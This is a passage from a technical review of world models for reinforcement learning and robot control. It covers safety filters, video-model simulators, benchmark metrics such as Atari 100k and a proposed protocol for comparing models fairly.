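PLDM evaded the chaser better than HILP did. The goal-conditioned methods could not attempt this task because they can only move towards a state. The result shows how easily a planner can switch tasks, but it is a weak test of the latent state because reaching a goal and avoiding a chaser both depend on the agent's position, which the model had already learned to represent. Planning was also about 100 times slower than running a model-free policy.

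*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compared reconstructing and reconstruction-free models on a wider range of rewards. The agents explored using *intrinsic rewards*, which an agent computes for itself, such as a bonus for reaching states that its model predicts badly. The study combined 24 such rewards with DreamerV3, NE-Dreamer and R2-Dreamer. Task rewards trained separate reward predictors and policies but did not affect the world model.

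They called a test *zero-shot* if the agent had not practised the task itself. On 25 simulated control tasks with joint readings as input, many versions of DreamerV3 did as well as an agent trained on the task. On Craftax, a fast version of Crafter, the best reached 51% of that level. Which loss worked best depended on the input:

- **Images.** DreamerV3 did best on Craftax, and combined especially well with curiosity when transferring from standing to walking and running.
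- **Joint readings.** R2-Dreamer supported strong transfer on the same walking and running tasks, so reconstruction was not necessary there.

The image results are consistent with the argument that reconstruction preserves information before anyone knows what it will be used for. They don't isolate the effect of reconstruction, because the three agents also differed in their auxiliary networks and loss weights.

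For *few-shot* tests, Keller and colleagues kept the world model and the stored experience but reset the policy, critic and reward predictor. After 500,000 steps of practice on Craftax, the best version of DreamerV3 scored 15.8, compared with 5.9 for an agent that started from scratch. That agent would need about 3.1 million steps to catch up. But exploration had already taken 5 million steps, so starting from scratch would have taken fewer steps overall for a single known task. Exploration is worthwhile if several tasks share the model, or if it can happen before anyone has chosen the reward.

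On Craftax, increasing the number of policy updates inside the fixed model from 50,000 to 500,000 did not further improve zero-shot performance and made later adaptation much worse. Keller and colleagues suggest that the longer training in imagination specialized the policy to the parts of the game that the model already represented well.

### Safety rules added after training

A safety rule that arrives after training acts like a new reward. If $c(s,a)$ is the cost of breaking the rule, such as running over a cat's tail, the agent should now maximise

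$$r'(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\,c(s,a),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how serious a violation is. A control-oriented model trained on $r$ alone may lack the facts behind $c$, and the other families may lose them for other reasons. Wang and colleagues note that a compact latent state may compress a hazard away, while a realistic video may hide errors in the physics.

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, worked out what such a loss costs. A safety filter checks each proposed action and switches to a backup policy if the action looks dangerous. They divide recorded pairs of latent state and action into cells of similar pairs. If cell $j$ contains $a_j$ safe and $b_j$ unsafe examples, the *overlap* is

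$$D_0=\frac{\sum_{j:\,b_j\ge1}a_j}{\sum_j a_j} ,$$

the share of safe examples that have an unsafe one in their cell. A filter that makes one decision per cell can stop every recorded accident only by also refusing at least this share of safe actions. If a quarter of the robot's harmless movements share a cell with one that hit a tail, such a filter must block at least a quarter of all harmless movements. A trained classifier can make finer distinctions within a cell, but not between two situations with exactly the same latent state and action.

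Mootz and colleagues compared three ways of using safety labels in a visual navigation task: training a classifier on the frozen world model's latent state, including the labels in the world model's own training, and training a separate safety encoder. They set each filter's threshold using the same limit on the probability of letting an unsafe action through. The separate encoder had the lowest overlap, refused the fewest safe actions and let the planner reach the most goals. This approach leaves the planner's model unchanged, so a designer could add a safety encoder to a MuZero-style agent without retraining the whole system.

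No encoder can recover information that the sensors did not record. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tests a safety filter that was supposed to make a robot arm lift a pan of wax away from a hotplate before the wax passed 72°C. The filter succeeded in all 20 trials with an ordinary camera and an infrared one, but failed in 85% of trials with only the ordinary camera. Both versions used a Dreamer world model, which learns to reconstruct every pixel, but this did not help when the pixels barely showed the temperature.

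The usual accuracy score understated the problem because most frames were safe. A classifier using the ordinary camera's features correctly labelled 87% of frames as safe or unsafe, but by a measure based on mutual information, those features removed only about 22% of the uncertainty about safety, compared with 80% for infrared. Kim and colleagues found that using infrared data during training could improve safety even if only the ordinary camera was available later. The infrared data taught the model which visual signs go with heat, and the robot also became more cautious.

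*AnySafe* (2025) lets users change the safety constraint while the robot is running. It marks a state as unsafe if it is similar enough to a specified failure in the latent space of a pretrained world model. This is like choosing a new goal image, except that the user specifies what to avoid. The method works only for hazards that the latent state encodes.

### When one task is enough

Many systems never need a new reward. The rules of Go are fixed, and a program that plays it gains nothing from predicting the colour of the board. A designer can also list several requirements in advance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a network that serves drones. A model of this network could be useful without being a full simulator if it predicts service failures, energy use and safety-related costs. This is a good argument for control-oriented models when the list of requirements is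 complete.

If the list is incomplete, the agent can learn the new reward from further experience. *Investigating the role of model-based learning in exploration and transfer* (2023) supports this with experiments in which model-based agents that had explored without rewards transferred to new tasks better than a model-free agent with the same architecture. But relearning can be slow. In a test called Local Change Adaptation, an agent learns a task with two targets, one of which gives a larger reward. The experimenter then changes the rewards so that the other target is better, but the agent gathers new experience only near the target that used to be better. As *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) explains, the agent must change its behaviour almost everywhere without revisiting most of the places where its behaviour must change.

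When the reward changes, an agent with a good model should be able to adapt by updating the reward and planning again. In *The LoCA Regret* (2020), MuZero adapted much better than a model-free method on the simple Mountain Car task, but still fell well short of ideal. The paper suggests that tying the model to the agent's current policy helps the agent learn one task quickly but makes it slower to adapt. Later findings by He and colleagues are consistent with this. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) reported poor adaptation in two other deep model-based methods.

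Part of the trouble is that the replay buffer still contains the old rewards, so the model keeps learning them alongside the new ones. Deleting all the old data would make the model forget the rest of the environment. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) introduces a buffer that removes old samples only when they are close to new ones. DreamerV2 adapted successfully with this change, so its earlier difficulty does not show that its latent state lacked the necessary information.

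Relearning is harder to rely on for safety because the new examples have to include failures. The calibration method that Mootz and colleagues use needs at least 19 recorded unsafe actions, separate from those used in training, to let through at most 5% of unsafe actions. Collecting them is a nuisance when a robot spills rice, but if it works around people or cats, the designer would need to get them from a simulator or from past accidents.

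## Do realistic simulations make agents more capable?

A simulator can replace past accidents as a source of unsafe examples only if it simulates failures accurately. Suppose a robot arm closes its gripper just beside a cup and then lifts. In reality the cup stays on the table, but a video model trained mostly on successful grasps may show the cup rising with the gripper, in a clip sharp enough to pass for a recording.

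### What video metrics measure

Developers usually judge generated video with scores like these:

- **PSNR** (peak signal-to-noise ratio) puts the average squared pixel error between a generated frame and the real one on a logarithmic scale. Higher is better.
- **LPIPS** measures how far apart the two frames are in the features of a pretrained image network, which tracks human judgements of similarity better than raw pixels do.
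- **FVD** is the Fréchet video distance used earlier for Dreamer 4. It compares whole sets of clips, not matching pairs.
- **Vision-language models** can rate a clip for physical plausibility, or for how well it follows an instruction.

All of them can miss the false lift. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, PSNR is $-10\log_{10}(\text{MSE})$. If the misplaced cup affects 0.5% of the pixels and each is wrong by 0.5, the mean squared error is 0.00125 and the PSNR is 29 dB. A video with the correct outcome but an error of 0.05 in every pixel has a mean squared error of 0.0025 and scores only 26 dB. FVD compares whole sets of clips, so it would stay the same if someone shuffled the clips among the action sequences that produced them. A vision-language model may detect a cup passing through a table, but a clean lift looks correct without the information that the gripper should have missed.

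None of these scores tests whether an agent with access to the video would do its job better.

### Choosing actions with generated video

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *World-in-World*, tested this directly by adding video models to existing agents and counting completed tasks. The agent repeats a cycle:

1. **Propose.** A policy suggests several plans.
2. **Simulate.** The world model generates a video of each plan. A common interface translates the plan into whatever the model accepts, such as a text prompt, a camera path or low-level actions.
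3. **Revise.** A second policy scores the videos and chooses or improves a plan. The agent acts on it, observes the result and starts again.

These are the main results with a vision-language model as the base policy:

| Task | Test size | Base policy alone | With the best world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a partly hidden object | 551 episodes | 50.27% | 64.79% |
| Find the place shown in an image | 144 episodes | 35.42% | 46.53% |
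| Explore, then answer a question | 184 questions | 45.7 (answer score) | 48.6 |
| Manipulate objects with a robot arm | 200 episodes | 44.5% | 46.5% |

The last column shows the best of at least seven models each time, which slightly overstates the method's benefit, but the first two gains are still substantial. In the recognition task, the agent also used the generated views as extra evidence for its answer, so the gain does not come only from better movement.

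The manipulation gain is four episodes out of 200, and none of the off-the-shelf models improved on the base policy. A world model helped much more when a weaker policy proposed the plans. It raised success from 24.0% to 44.7%, about the same rate the vision-language model achieved without any simulation.

Zhang and colleagues found that good-looking video did not reliably lead to success on the recognition task. Success was more closely related to controllability, which they measured as one minus the LPIPS distance between the predicted and real views after the same actions. A standard image metric such as LPIPS can therefore be informative if it compares views that result from the same actions.

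Extra training on recordings with actions also helped. It raised the recognition score of Stable Video Diffusion, which has 1.5 billion parameters, from 57.71% to 60.98%, above the 58.26% of an unmodified 14-billion-parameter model, Wan2.1. But the best result, 64.79%, came from Runway Gen4, a commercial model that takes only text prompts and received no extra training. A strong general video model can apparently make up for coarse controls when the task mostly involves looking around.

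Raising the average number of simulated futures per episode from 3 to 11 also increased success with Stable Video Diffusion from 53.36% to 60.98%. DINO-WM's planner, by contrast, found worse plans when it searched for too long, but it optimised actions directly instead of choosing among a few proposals.

### Do better video scores mean more useful models?

*WorldArena* (Shang, Li et al., 2026) scored 14 models on 16 video metrics, covering image quality, motion, consistency, physics, 3D structure and controllability, and averaged the metrics into one composite score. The composite correlated more strongly with human judgement (0.825) than with the models' usefulness as a source of training data (0.600) or their success at planning actions (0.360).

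The drop is suggestive, but the last two figures come from six models and two simulated tasks, adjusting a bottle and pressing a bell. With six models, a standard 95% interval runs from about −0.64 to 0.91 around 0.360, and from about −0.41 to 0.95 around 0.600, so the data are compatible with either no relation or a strong one.

Each model generated 25 trajectories to train π0.5, a general-purpose robot policy. The table shows the individual results, along with the results when the models planned the actions themselves.

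| Source | Bottle, as training data | Bell, as training data | Bottle, planning | Bell, planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WoW | 45% | 71% | 20% | 21% |
| RoboMaster | 7% | 68% | 8% | 20% |
| TesserAct | 1% | 35% | 1% | 35% |
| Real data | 77% | 66% | – | – |

Without task-specific training, π0.5 succeeded 2% of the time on the bottle task and 5% on the bell task. Synthetic data from two models matched or slightly beat real data on the bell task, but on the bottle task every model's synthetic data was much less effective than real data. Planning with any of the models also performed much worse than the policy trained on real data.

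The composite itself is part of the problem. One of its controllability metrics generates videos for three different instructions and measures how much they differ, so a model can score well even if all three videos are wrong. The text-controlled version of Nvidia's Cosmos-Predict 2.5 had the highest score on this metric, 0.142, but scored only 0.082 for the accuracy of the arm's path. Ctrl-World, a video model controlled by robot actions, scored 0.021 on the same metric and 0.477 for path accuracy. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) also found in *ProWorld* that lowering the frame rate can substantially raise the motion scores without improving the video, and they left the motion metrics and the composite out of their own results.

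*RoboWM-Bench* (2026) tests whether a robot could carry out what a generated video shows. It gives a model a starting image and a task, converts the resulting video into robot actions, and runs them in a conventional simulator. Videos that looked plausible did not always produce actions that worked. Wrong contact points and warped objects were common causes of failure, and success fell on longer tasks. Videos of human hands gave better results than videos of robot arms, probably because hands are far more common in the training data. Fine-tuning Cosmos-Predict 2.5 on 50 recordings per task helped considerably.

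This benchmark tests a different skill from simulation, because the model chooses the robot's actions and can pick an easy grasp. A simulator has to show the result of any action it receives, including a bad one.

### Practising inside a video model

Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *WorldArena 2.0*, trained π0.5 inside seven learned simulators, then tested it in RoboTwin, a conventional simulator of two-armed robots. The policy had already learned to imitate expert demonstrations. With a learned reward model, the results for the two best simulators were:

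| Training | Press bell | Adjust bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 43.75% | 55.08% |
| Then practice in WoVR | 75.00% | 67.19% |
| Then practice in Ctrl-World | 69.53% | 70.70% |
| Then practice in RoboTwin itself | 87.30% | 78.90% |

This is some of the strongest evidence for generative models as training environments. All 42 combinations of simulator, task and reward model improved on imitation. However, each combination had only one training run, and the reported score comes from the checkpoint that did best on the evaluation episodes. These limitations could explain the smallest gain, about one percentage point, but not a gain of 31 points.

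On a physical robot, the policies also got further through a bottle-lifting task. Over ten trials per policy, average progress through reaching, grasping and lifting was 10% after imitation, 25% after practice in WoVR and 30% after practice in Ctrl-World.

Using other video models to plan or produce training data worked less well outside simulation. Jin and colleagues tried six models in both roles on two physical tasks, pouring water and wiping a table. In 14 of the 24 combinations, the robot failed all ten trials. Ten failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to 28%, so ten trials are too few to rank the weaker models. The correlation between success in RoboTwin and on the robot was 0.348, which is not statistically significant with six models.

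A better predictor could still help a lot. A network that chooses actions succeeded at the bottle task 66% of the time when it received the real future frames instead of predictions, compared with 32% with no future frames and 33% with the frames in the wrong order.

The useful part of a prediction may be small, though. In experiments with touch sensors, Genie Envisioner predicted touch images with a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.456, well above Vidar's 0.278. Yet Vidar plugged in an HDMI cable in seven of ten trials and Genie Envisioner in none. The models ranked in the same order on this task as they did in accuracy at predicting when contact began and ended. Wan 2.2, which always succeeded, was 97% accurate, Vidar 95% and Genie Envisioner 88%. All three failed every trial at lifting a bottle.

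### Ranking policies without a robot

The 2,500 trials reported for the robot policy OpenVLA took 100 hours of human work, according to *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026). A learned simulator can be useful for such trials even if it never improves an agent directly, as long as success rates in the simulator track the real ones.

Some of the best results come from an easier version of the problem, in which the model receives actions that the policy has already chosen. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) evaluated six policies this way, with 90 sessions each, and the predicted success rates correlated with the real ones at 0.983. A closed-loop test is harder because the policy has to react to generated frames, so a badly drawn handle can change its next action.

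ProWorld is a video model for closed-loop tests. It predicts the robot's joint positions as well as several camera views, because many policies need both as input. Wang and colleagues tested it against a physical robot with three policies and four tasks. Across the 12 policy-task combinations, the correlation between success rates in generated video and on the real robot was 0.95, compared with 0.67 for Cosmos 3 Nano and 0.33 for Ctrl-World.

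Ma and colleagues studied what makes a model good at this job by chaining 324,000 short generated segments into full episodes. Human annotators scored each episode from 0 to 3. Episodes with the correct outcome received at least 2, even if the objects looked distorted, and those with the wrong outcome received at most 1, even if the video was convincing. By this measure, following the robot's actions consistently over a long episode mattered more than short-term realism.

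The errors can still be large enough to mislead a developer. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* reports a test in which some video models ranked the policy Octo above OpenVLA, although OpenVLA did better on the real robot.

### Why the results for Ctrl-World conflict

Ctrl-World's correlation of 0.33 is surprising because the model had done well in WorldArena's own test of policy evaluation. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) later found a lower correlation in *WorldFailBench*.

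| Source | Where the policies really ran | Policies compared | Ctrl-World's correlation | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shang and colleagues | RoboTwin | five versions of π0.5 | strong | weaker for Cosmos-Predict 2.5 |
| Wang and colleagues | physical robot | three policies on four tasks, pooled | 0.33 | ProWorld, 0.95 |
| Zhang, Tang and colleagues | RoboTwin | five policies, compared within each of 20 tasks | 0.17 | best model, 0.60 |

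Since the first and last tests both used RoboTwin, the gap between simulation and reality can't be the whole explanation.

The choice of policies is a likely cause. Suppose a simulator's success rates equal the true ones plus an independent error. If the true rates have a standard deviation of $\sigma_s$ and the error has one of $\sigma_e$, the correlation is

$$\frac{\sigma_s}{\sqrt{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_e^2}} .$$

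With an error of 10 percentage points, the correlation is 0.95 for policies whose success rates vary by 30 points and 0.45 for policies that vary by 5. Shang and colleagues trained their five versions of π0.5 on between 10% and 100% of the data, which probably gave a wide spread of success rates. With only five policies, even a correlation of 0.9 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.09 to 0.99.

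Adaptation may matter as much. In WorldArena, all models with available training code received extra training on RoboTwin data. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned ProWorld on the robot and tasks used in their test, but they don't describe doing the same for Ctrl-World. Ctrl-World also doesn't predict the robot's joint positions, so a policy that needs them gets less accurate feedback than it would from ProWorld. Separating these causes would require fine-tuning both models on the same data and testing them with the same policies.

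Video quality does not resolve the conflict either. On TriWorldBench, a video benchmark with three camera views, DreamDojo ranked second of five models and Ctrl-World ranked last. But in WorldFailBench, DreamDojo's correlation with real success was −0.31, worse than Ctrl-World's.

### Whether failures stay failures

In several of these tests, learned simulators overstated how often policies succeeded. This was true of both models in WorldArena's policy test and both in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026). The error is often largest for weak policies, because they fail more often and the model wrongly shows some of those failures as successes. This can change how policies rank against each other, which a constant error would not.

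A simulator may give the right success rate for a policy but misrepresent how the policy fails. Zhang, Tang and colleagues compared seven models with RoboTwin on whether a policy failed through bad planning or bad execution, at which stage of the task it failed, and which scene changes made it fail. They also ran RoboTwin a second time from the same starting scenes to measure how much the results vary by chance.

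Repeat runs of the simulator correlated with the original runs at 0.94 for success rates and 0.90 for the stages at which policies failed. The best learned model, DW05, correlated with the simulator at 0.60 for success rates but only 0.05 for failure stages. In a task of arranging blocks by size, one policy failed to grasp the small block in 66% of simulator episodes and failed to place it in 16%. In DreamDojo, it failed at grasping in 6% of episodes and at placing in 46%. A developer who relied on DreamDojo would therefore try to improve the policy's placing, although grasping was the main problem.

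The third comparison used 60 pairs of similar scenes in which a policy's success rate differed by at least 30 percentage points. The differences were then measured again with new random seeds. The learned models understated the difference in 95% of cases. For example, turning a bottle by a further 20 degrees cut one policy's success rate from 100% to 0%, but four of the seven models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 points. This is a serious weakness for safety testing, which often aims to find the conditions in which a policy stops working.

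Training a world model on failures makes its estimates of policies' success rates more accurate. Wang and colleagues took successful simulated grasps, shifted the arm slightly so that it missed, and recorded what happened. Adding these examples raised ProWorld's correlation only from 0.93 to 0.95, but it reduced the model's overestimates of weak policies more noticeably. On the fitted line, a policy with a real success rate of 10% appeared to succeed 26% of the time without the failure data and 19% with it. *DreamTrue* (2026) reports a similar gain from training on alternative actions. Its average error in success rates fell from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, and its ranking of 24 combinations of task, policy and difficulty had a correlation of 0.937 with the simulator's.

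*World Models Dream of Success* (2026) checked whether such gains come merely from more training. A version of Ctrl-World adapted to simulated household tasks was too optimistic about the failing action in 27 of 30 action pairs. Further training on successful demonstrations reduced this only to 26, while training that included failures reduced it to 21. The same approach worked better on a physical arm moving a cup, where overoptimistic predictions fell from 13 of 15 to 6.

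## Why a single leaderboard misleads and what a fair comparison reports

Ctrl-World was one of the two best simulators for training policies but did poorly at evaluating them in two of three tests, so its rank depends on what it is used for. Developers would still like a single ranking, and the closest thing to one in reinforcement learning is Atari 100k.

### What Atari 100k scores combine

The benchmark's two hours of play in each of 26 games come to 100,000 steps, because every action lasts four frames. For each game, researchers compute the human-normalised score

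$$\frac{\text{agent}-\text{random}}{\text{human}-\text{random}},$$

and then take the mean or median over the games.

| Agent | Tree search before acting | Parameters (millions) | Hours per game on one RTX 3090 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero V2 | yes | – | – | 2.43 | 1.29 |
| BBF | no | 39 | – | 2.25 | 0.92 |
| EfficientZero | yes | – | – | 1.94 | 1.09 |
| Simulus | no | – | 23–25 | 1.65 | 0.98 |
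| TWISTER | no | – | 10–11 | 1.62 | 0.77 |
| DIAMOND | no | 13.5 | 145–150 | 1.46 | 0.37 |
| STORM | no | 18.8 | 5–5.5 | 1.27 | 0.58 |
| DreamerV3 | no | 18 | 4–4.5 | 1.25 | 0.49 |

Simulus, TWISTER and STORM all train a policy on imagined rollouts, as Dreamer does. The training times come from *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (Lu, Xia and colleagues, 2026), which reran five of the agents on the same type of GPU.

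The top-ranked agent, from *EfficientZero V2* (2024), also beat DreamerV3 on 50 of 66 tasks across several benchmarks. It searches before it acts and, according to *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), also averages over the search's simulated trajectories to compute value targets. Its lead over DreamerV3 could therefore come from a better model, the search, or better training targets.

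BBF, the agent in second place, has no world model to plan with or train in. *Bigger, Better, Faster* reports that BBF performs about as well as the original EfficientZero with at most a quarter of the runtime. However, comparing BBF with world-model agents doesn't isolate the value of prediction, because one of BBF's losses trains its encoder to predict future latent states.

Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, improved BBF by averaging the value estimates of five copies. This raised the interquartile mean score from 0.84 to 0.96, with five training runs per game. Widening a single network to a similar size lowered the score to 0.72. The ensemble has 195 million parameters and needs about eight times as much computation as BBF. Its gain of 0.12, achieved without a world model, is slightly larger than the gap between DIAMOND (0.64)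 and DreamerV3 (0.54) on the same measure.

Agents also receive different inputs. DIAMOND and Dreamer receive 64 by 64 colour images, while *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* stacks four greyscale frames of 84 by 84 pixels and reduces every reward to −1, 0 or +1.

Tuning can also differ between methods. *JEDI* (Lim, Shah and colleagues, 2026) combined a JEPA with diffusion and approximately matched DIAMOND's mean score, using 38 GPU hours per game instead of 98. But for each game it reports the better result from two batch sizes. If both settings are equally good and each average score has a standard error of $\sigma$, picking the higher one adds $\sigma/\sqrt\pi\approx0.56\sigma$ on average.

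### How the choice of average changes the order

By mean score, BBF beats EfficientZero and DIAMOND beats both STORM and DreamerV3. By median, all three of those results reverse.

The mean depends heavily on a few games in which agents far exceed the human score. Boxing, Krull, Up N Down and Crazy Climber supply 62% of DreamerV3's total. The median doesn't depend on how large those wins are, but with 26 games it is the average of the 13th and 14th ranked scores, so one changed result can move it a lot. TWISTER's published score on Freeway is 32, but when Lu, Xia and colleagues reran it, the agent never scored in that game. Changing that result to zero would lower TWISTER's mean only from 1.62 to 1.58, but would cut its median from 0.77 to 0.44.

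The interquartile mean is a reasonable compromise, although choosing an average doesn't settle which games matter. Lim and colleagues add a harmonic mean, which gives more weight to games where an agent does badly, because JEDI's strengths are in different games from DIAMOND's. Results also depend on which part of training is scored. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) compares an agent called Wayfarer with DreamerV3 over 200 million frames, and Wayfarer looks better when scored by the area under the whole learning curve than by the average over the last tenth of training.

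An agent's published scores also change between papers. The DIAMOND paper lists a mean of 1.10 for DreamerV3, while *NASDAQ* (2026), which introduces a model-free agent, lists 1.25. Between the two papers, DreamerV3's score fell from 31 to 10 in Breakout and rose from 15,565 to 19,230 in Road Runner.

### Does a strong agent have a strong model?

Most of the agents in the table learn inside their own models. Lu, Xia and colleagues tested whether the best players also have the best models. They froze each agent's final model, trained a new policy from scratch inside it using that agent's own learning method, and then had the new policy play 20 episodes of the real game. Pong scores run from −21 to 21.

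| Agent | Pong, original agent | Pong, new policy | 26 games, original agent | 26 games, new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 | 1.73 | 1.29 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 | – | – |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 | 1.03 | −0.14 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 | 1.41 | 0.53 |
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 | 0.81 | 0.27 |

The last two columns are means of the paper's normalised game scores. Running DIAMOND on all 26 games would have taken about 17 days per game. The new policy did worse in 93 of 104 comparisons.

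The problem is less severe for Simulus than the Pong result suggests. Its new policies kept three quarters of its average score and did better than the published DreamerV3 agent. STORM's new policies did worse than random play. They scored zero in 13 games, including Crazy Climber, where random play earns about 10,780. These zeros suggest that the policies got stuck repeating an action, which is consistent with another finding that STORM's model responded poorly to actions. By this test, DreamerV3 had a better model than STORM, even though STORM's agent beat DreamerV3's.

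One explanation is that such a model only has to be accurate near its own agent's current behaviour. Each agent's original policy produced consistent rollouts in its own model, but when an outside policy took over, balls vanished or reversed direction in mid-air. While an agent is learning, new experience keeps correcting these errors. To test this, Lu, Xia and colleagues froze the models at various points while the original policies went on learning. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse, TWISTER was less affected, Simulus did not get worse, and STORM showed no steady pattern, so continual correction explains part of the gap.

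Each agent had only one training run, and the DreamerV3 run averaged 0.81 instead of the published 1.25, so results for single games are unreliable. The overall pattern is too consistent to be noise, and it shows that an agent's score is poor evidence of how well its model works as a standalone simulator, though the model may still have been very useful for training that agent.

The study also tried to fix the models by adding a loss on the ball alone:

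$$\mathcal L_{\text{ball}}=\frac{\sum_p m_p\,(o_p-\hat o_p)^2}{\max\big(1,\sum_p m_p\big)},$$

where $m_p$ is 1 for pixels that belong to the ball and 0 elsewhere. Dividing by the number of such pixels stops the ball's small size from reducing its weight. In a separate test with three training runs per model, this improved the Pong scores of new policies by 6 to 12 points for every model except STORM's. The best average was still only −1.0, and someone had to specify that the ball mattered.

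### Problems that a better average can't solve

**Latent errors have no common unit.** Take any JEPA, divide its latent states by ten, and adjust the predictor to match:

$$e'(o)=\tfrac1{10}e(o),\qquad f'(z,a)=\tfrac1{10}f(10z,a).$$

Dividing all predicted and encoded latents by ten makes the squared prediction error a hundred times smaller, but a planner that minimises latent distance still chooses the same actions. SIGReg fixes the scale, but two encoders with the same scale can still encode different information. A decoder like Cheung and He's gives the errors a shared physical unit, although it also adds errors of its own.

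**An agent's score depends on its planner and policy as well as its world model.** Lu, Xia and colleagues also trained policies in the frozen models with a single method that learns from generated images. The Pong score fell from −9.6 to −19.7 with DIAMOND's model and rose from −13.3 to −8.4 with TWISTER's. DIAMOND's model dropped from first of five to third, although the model itself had not changed.

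An average over several uses hides which of them a model is good at. For instance, WorldArena's composite of video metrics tracked human judgement much more closely than it tracked success at planning. A developer who wants to rank robot policies learns little from a number that combines image quality, planning and data generation.

**Many differences are within the noise.** In the *NASDAQ* tests, a model-free agent called SPR averaged 180 on Bank Heist over five seeds, with a 95% interval from 34 to 432. Robot tasks have the same problem, and one model's success on Cube varied by 26 points between evaluation seeds. If two models both succeed about 80% of the time and each gets $n$ independent test episodes, the 95% margin on their difference is about

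$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2\times0.8\times0.2}{n}} .$$

When two models each succeed in about 80% of episodes, the 95% margin of error on the difference between their success rates is about 16 percentage points with 50 test episodes per model. Reducing it to 5 points takes about 490 episodes per model. Testing both models from the same starting positions usually narrows the margin, but variation between training runs widens it.

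### What published evaluations leave out

To make clear what a result supports, Yu and colleagues sort evaluations into eight levels:

| Level | Question | Typical measurement |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Does the output look real? | video distance, human preference |
| L1 | Does it match a recorded future? | pixel or latent error |
| L2 | Does it fit the instruction and the scene? | ratings from vision-language models |
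| L3 | Is it physically plausible? | tests of contact and object permanence |
| L4 | Do different actions have the right effects? | several actions from one starting point |
| L5 | Are predicted rewards and outcomes correct? | value error, calibration of success rates |
| L6 | Does the model rank policies correctly? | correlation, share of pairs in the right order |
| L7 | Does using the model improve decisions? | planning success, gain in return |

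A paper counts at a level if it reports at least one number that addresses that level's question. A demonstration video alone does not count. Most papers count at several levels, but a model can skip some. LeWorldModel plans well (L7) but generates no images, so it cannot be evaluated at L0.

Yu and colleagues then looked at about 40 papers whose models were meant for training or evaluating policies, producing data or planning. The papers most often measured accuracy on recorded futures (L1) and final success (L7). Many reported nothing in between, which makes it hard to tell whether success came from the model, the reward predictor or the optimiser. Only about a dozen tested policy ranking. Essentially none measured how far the model overrates a policy that was optimised inside it, even though model exploitation has been a known problem for decades.

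The counting rule is easy to check but doesn't measure how strong a test is. A correlation over five policies counts for L6 just as a correlation over fifty would. Yu and colleagues recommend reporting a profile of all eight levels. When a single score is needed, they suggest combining L4 to L7 and giving zero to any model that fails a minimum standard at L4, L5 or L6. For robots handling objects on a table, one of those standards requires a model to rank at least 75% of policy pairs correctly. With five policies, a model that ranked them at random would meet this standard 12% of the time.

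*Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) asks whether prediction helps a robot more than a policy that maps observations and instructions straight to actions, and concludes that nobody can tell yet. Of 160 benchmarks, 138 don't compare the two approaches, 11 do so partially and 11 explicitly. Only four turn a model's predictions into actions and score the result.

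Even the count of 11 may be too high, because it includes CoPhy, a 2019 test of physical reasoning that predates the common use of policies of this kind. World-in-World, which the survey counts as a partial comparison, comes closer to what is needed because it runs the same base policy with and without a world model. Jena and colleagues want such comparisons made under one protocol, with a separate result for each ability, since prediction should help more with hidden objects or long tasks than with a simple grasp.

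### The case for a common test

Someone who buys a robot vacuum cleaner cares about a clean floor, not latent errors. A closed-loop test directly measures whether the robot cleans the floor, and it covers every part of the system that the buyer will use. Atari 100k is also a good test for choosing a complete agent to learn a similar game from two hours of play. A shared test makes it harder for developers to pick tasks that suit their own method.

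A behavioural test can also cover more than one reward. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, propose a protocol called WorldTest with two phases:

1. The agent learns what type of test to expect, then explores an environment without rewards. It can reset the environment and decides for itself when to stop.
2. The protocol changes the environment, sets a goal, and scores only what the agent does.

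Pixel models, latent models and people can all take the same test if it doesn't require reading the agent's internal state. AutumnBench applies this idea to 43 small grid worlds with three tasks each, 129 in total. The agent has to fill in hidden parts of a final image, notice when the rules of the environment change, or plan a route to a target arrangement. The 517 people tested did substantially better than five general-purpose AI models, but those models date from 2025, so the size of the gap is probably out of date.

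The test still measures a whole agent. A JEPA or a video model needs a way to explore and a way to choose actions before it can be tested, and Warrier and colleagues attribute the gap between people and AI to exploration and updating beliefs. Someone comparing prediction losses would therefore have to give every model the same exploration data and planner. Results from grid worlds also may not carry over to cameras and robot arms.

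The protocol also favors some of the four families over others. A MuZero-style model learns from rewards, and the first phase has none, so it would enter the second phase with almost nothing learned. This is fair if the declared use is handling unknown future tasks, but the protocol would be poorly suited to choosing a program for a known task such as playing Go.

### A protocol for comparing world models

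The following protocol builds on the one from Yu and colleagues and adds controls for the problems above.

1. **Declare the use**, along with the tasks, the kinds of policy, the available actions and the planning horizon. The use determines the main result:

| Declared use | Main result | Needed for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | success in the real environment | the same planner with the true simulator, where one exists |
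| Training a policy | real return of a new policy trained in the frozen model | the policy before that training |
| Evaluating policies | agreement with real success rates | repeated real trials, to show the noise |
| Producing data | gain in a policy trained on the data | the same amount of real data |

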